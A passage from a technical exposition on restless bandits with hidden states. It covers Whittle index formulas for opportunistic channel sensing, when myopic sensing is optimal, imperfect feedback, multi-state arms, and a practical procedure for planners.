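When the belief is between $p_{01}$ and $b^*$, it rises while the channel is idle, so the user may rest for a while and then return. Liu and Zhao's formula for this range also uses the number of idle steps until the belief crosses the threshold. At or below $p_{01}$, and at or above $p_{11}$, the index is just $b$. For $p_{11} = 0.8$, $p_{01} = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formulas give:

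| Steps since the last reading | Belief after "good" | Index | Belief after "bad" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.762 | 0.320 | 0.386 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.735 | 0.392 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.716 | 0.435 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 0.539 | 0.704 | 0.461 | 0.620 |
| Long run | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.500 | 0.685 |

Suppose the user has two channels and can sense one per step. The first is the channel in the table, with a belief of 0.5. The second is good with probability 0.55 at every step, whatever happened before, so its index is always 0.55. A one-step greedy user compares 0.55 with 0.5, stays on the second channel forever and earns 5.5. The Whittle index policy starts with the first channel and stays on it until it turns bad. The policy then uses the second channel for three steps, until the first channel's index has climbed back above 0.55, and tries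 the first channel again. This earns about 6.14, which is optimal, because the second channel acts exactly like a subsidy of 0.55 for leaving the first one idle.

Liu and Zhao also give a fast way to compute the relaxed upper bound. The slope of the expression in step 4 is the total expected idle time minus $(N-M)/(1-\gamma)$, so the best subsidy is where the slope changes from negative to positive. For two channels like the one in the table, both with a belief of 0.5, and one play per step, the slope changes sign at $m = 0.577$ and the bound is 6.74. This is about 6% above the optimal value of 6.35 because the relaxed player may sense both channels when both look promising and make up for it by sensing neither at other times.

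### When the one-step greedy policy is optimal

A channel's Whittle index rises with the belief that the channel is good. If all channels have the same transition probabilities and rewards, the channel most likely to be good has the highest index, so the Whittle index policy is the one-step greedy policy.

*Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2008) proves that this policy is optimal when the channels are independent and identical, the user senses one channel per step without error, and $p_{11} \ge p_{01}$. The result holds for any number of channels, with or without a deadline, and for discounted or average rewards.

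The user doesn't need to calculate beliefs. They rank the channels once by their initial beliefs and sense the first one until it is bad, then move it to the end of the list and sense the next. The list stays in order of belief because a channel just seen bad has the lowest possible belief, and idle channels keep their relative order. The user needs to know only that $p_{11} \ge p_{01}$, not the exact transition probabilities.

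To prove optimality, Ahmad and colleagues show that swapping two neighbouring channels into the right order never lowers the value. The hard part is bounding how much reward a bad start can lose. They imagine two users who go round the same circle of channels, each moving to the next channel after a bad reading. One starts at the best channel, and the other starts one place behind, at the worst. Both face the same random channel states. If the users meet, they collect the same rewards from then on, and until then the second user can fall behind by at most one reward. Sensing a good channel instead of a bad one gives an immediate reward of 1, which covers the largest later loss.

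If $p_{11} < p_{01}$, the one-step greedy policy is still optimal for two or three channels, and for any number when $\gamma \le 0.5$. With four channels it can be suboptimal, as Ahmad and colleagues show with a counterexample that has a deadline and no discounting.

When the user senses several channels at each step, the myopic policy is not always optimal. *On the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-channel Opportunistic Access* (2011) proves that it is optimal in some cases where the user senses two channels, and gives two counterexamples to its optimality in general. For average rewards, Liu and Zhao prove that on identical channels the Whittle index policy earns at least a fraction $M/N$ of the optimum, and at least half of it when $p_{11} < p_{01}$.

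### What happens with many arms

The relaxed bound holds even if the arms aren't indexable, but that doesn't guarantee that the Whittle index policy comes close to it. With many independent arms, random fluctuations tend to average out, so a player who plays $M$ arms on average will play close to $M$ at most steps. Requiring exactly $M$ at every step should then reduce the reward per arm only slightly.

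Weber and Weiss made this precise in 1990 for identical indexable arms with finitely many states and average rewards. As $N$ grows with $M/N$ fixed, the reward per arm under the Whittle index policy approaches the relaxed bound if a deterministic approximation of the whole system always settles at the same equilibrium. In a follow-up, they showed that this condition holds for arms with two or three states. It is hard to check for arms with more states, and later work on average rewards uses other policies that don't need it.

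Liu points out that these results don't transfer directly to hidden-state arms, which have infinitely many possible belief states. The theorem for two-state arms therefore doesn't cover a channel with two hidden states. The evidence for such arms comes mostly from simulations. In Liu and Zhao's tests with seven or eight different channels, the Whittle index policy was close to optimal, and the one-step greedy policy did much worse in the seven-channel test.

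### Imperfect readings

When readings contain no errors, a channel that the user has just sensed always has a belief of $p_{11}$ or $p_{01}$ for the next step. Errors remove this simplification. Niño-Mora (2026), in *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback*, considers arms where a success proves that the state is good, but a good arm succeeds only with probability $\kappa$. A failure changes a belief of $b$ to

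$$\frac{(1-\kappa)\,b}{1 - \kappa b},$$

and the state then moves as usual. Take $\kappa = 0.8$ and the transition probabilities from before. After a failure, a previous belief of 0.5 leads to a belief of 0.3 for the next step, and a previous belief of 0.8 leads to 0.467. With perfect readings, both would become 0.2. The belief now depends on a longer history, and a single threshold can produce complicated patterns of playing and resting.

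Earlier proofs of indexability for this model needed strong restrictions. One required $\gamma < 1/3$ and $p_{11} - p_{01} \le 1/5$, and another covered only $\gamma \le 1/2$. Niño-Mora instead considers the effect of playing an arm at the threshold now rather than leaving it idle, with the same threshold policy afterwards, and divides the extra discounted reward by the extra discounted number of plays. In the perfect-reading example at $b = 0.5$, playing now adds 1.786 to the discounted reward and 2.607 to the discounted number of plays, so the ratio is again 0.685.

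If this ratio and the threshold policies satisfy certain conditions, the arm is indexable and the ratio is its Whittle index. Niño-Mora proves the conditions for some ranges of the threshold. For the remaining range, a numerical search over many parameter values found no violations, which is good evidence but not a proof. The resulting policy usually beat the standard alternatives, often by a wide margin. But its gap to the relaxed bound was sometimes substantial, and in tests with two types of arm, the gap did not appear to vanish as the number of arms grew.

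*PCL-Indexability and Whittle Index for Restless Bandits with General Observation Models* (Liu, Jia and Zhang, 2023) allows any number of hidden states and any pattern of observation errors. Its algorithm replaces the infinite set of reachable beliefs with a finite one, then applies an index algorithm for arms with finitely many states. The paper reports very good results in simulations.

### More than two hidden states

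With two hidden states, a single number separates the beliefs where the player should play from those where the player should rest. With three states the boundary is a curve, and with four it is a surface. Nobody has a general formula for these boundaries, and without one the player can't tell how long an idle arm should rest.

Liu, in work since published in *Management Science*, replaces the true boundary with a flat one. To compute the index of a belief $b$, the method assumes that the player will play the arm whenever its expected immediate reward is above $r(b)$, and rest it otherwise. The calculation then has four steps:

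1. For each hidden state, take the belief that follows when the player sees the arm in that state. Let this belief drift, and count the idle steps until its expected reward exceeds $r(b)$. Do the same for the belief that follows one idle step from $b$.
2. Write the value of each starting belief as the subsidies collected while waiting plus the value of playing afterwards. With $X$ hidden states this gives $X$ linear equations.
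3. Add the condition that playing and resting are equally good at $b$, and solve for the subsidy.
4. Play the $M$ arms with the largest results, see their states, and repeat.

An arm satisfies relaxed indexability if step 3 has exactly one solution for every belief. This condition concerns the simplified threshold policy, so it doesn't imply that the arm is indexable in Whittle's sense. With two hidden states, the two conditions coincide and the index is exact. If step 3 has no unique solution, Liu uses the expected immediate reward instead. Once the waiting times are known, the computation per step grows as $X^3$ and linearly with the number of arms.

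Suppose an arm has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in its three states. It keeps its state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the player knows the arm is in the middle state, its index is 0.5. If it is equally likely to be in the worst or the best state, the expected reward is still 0.5 but the index is 0.716, because the player learns from one play whether the arm is worth staying on. Liu's method gives both indices exactly in this example, although it uses only immediate rewards to set its boundary.

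The method assumes that the arms are independent, that the player knows their transition probabilities and rewards, and that every play reveals the arm's state without error. In tests with seven three-state arms and $\gamma = 0.9999$, the policy was close to the optimum found by dynamic programming. With 20 to 60 arms, where the optimum is too hard to compute, it earned more than the one-step greedy policy over 100 steps. Relaxed indexability held in every numerical test, but Liu doesn't prove that it always holds or give a bound on the policy's loss.

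Liu and Jia (2026), in *From Relaxed Indexability to Exact Indexability*, improve the boundary by looking $t$ steps ahead instead of one. If the arm is indexable, the error in the index shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^t$ for large enough $t$. In tests on 2,715 three-state cases, with the index at depth 15 as the reference, the 95th-percentile error fell from 0.022 at depth 1 to 0.0009 at depth 8. When $\gamma$ is very close to 1, the guaranteed reduction is small at such depths, since $0.9999^8$ is still 0.9992. Still, looking two steps ahead ranked the arms correctly in a three-arm example with that discount factor.

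*Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) proves ordinary indexability for some three-state arms whose state the player sees exactly on each play. The proof assumes that rewards rise with the state and that better states lead to better next states in likelihood-ratio order, the same kind of ordering that simplifies the Gittins index. It also restricts the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

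### A practical order of steps

A planner whose idle arms keep changing can proceed as follows:

1. Check that the arms are independent. If they aren't, the problem doesn't split into single arms, and the planner needs a general POMDP method.
2. Test indexability. If no theorem covers the model, solve the single-arm problem for a range of subsidies and check that beliefs never leave the resting set as the subsidy rises. A finite grid of subsidies and beliefs can miss a violation, so passing this test is only evidence.
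3. Compute the index. Use Liu and Zhao's formula for two-state channels with perfect readings, and Liu's equations, with a few steps of lookahead, for more states. For other indexable arms, bisection on the subsidy works much as it does for the Gittins index.
4. Simulate the policy and compare its value with the relaxed bound. A small gap shows that the policy is nearly optimal. A large one is inconclusive, since the bound was 6% too high for the two identical channels even though the policy there was optimal.
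5. If the arms aren't indexable or the gap is too large, use a general planner such as POMCP or branch and bound. In branch and bound, the index policy's value can serve as the lower bound and the relaxed value as the upper bound. A planner who can't solve the single-arm problems exactly needs an upper bound on each of their values to keep the total valid.
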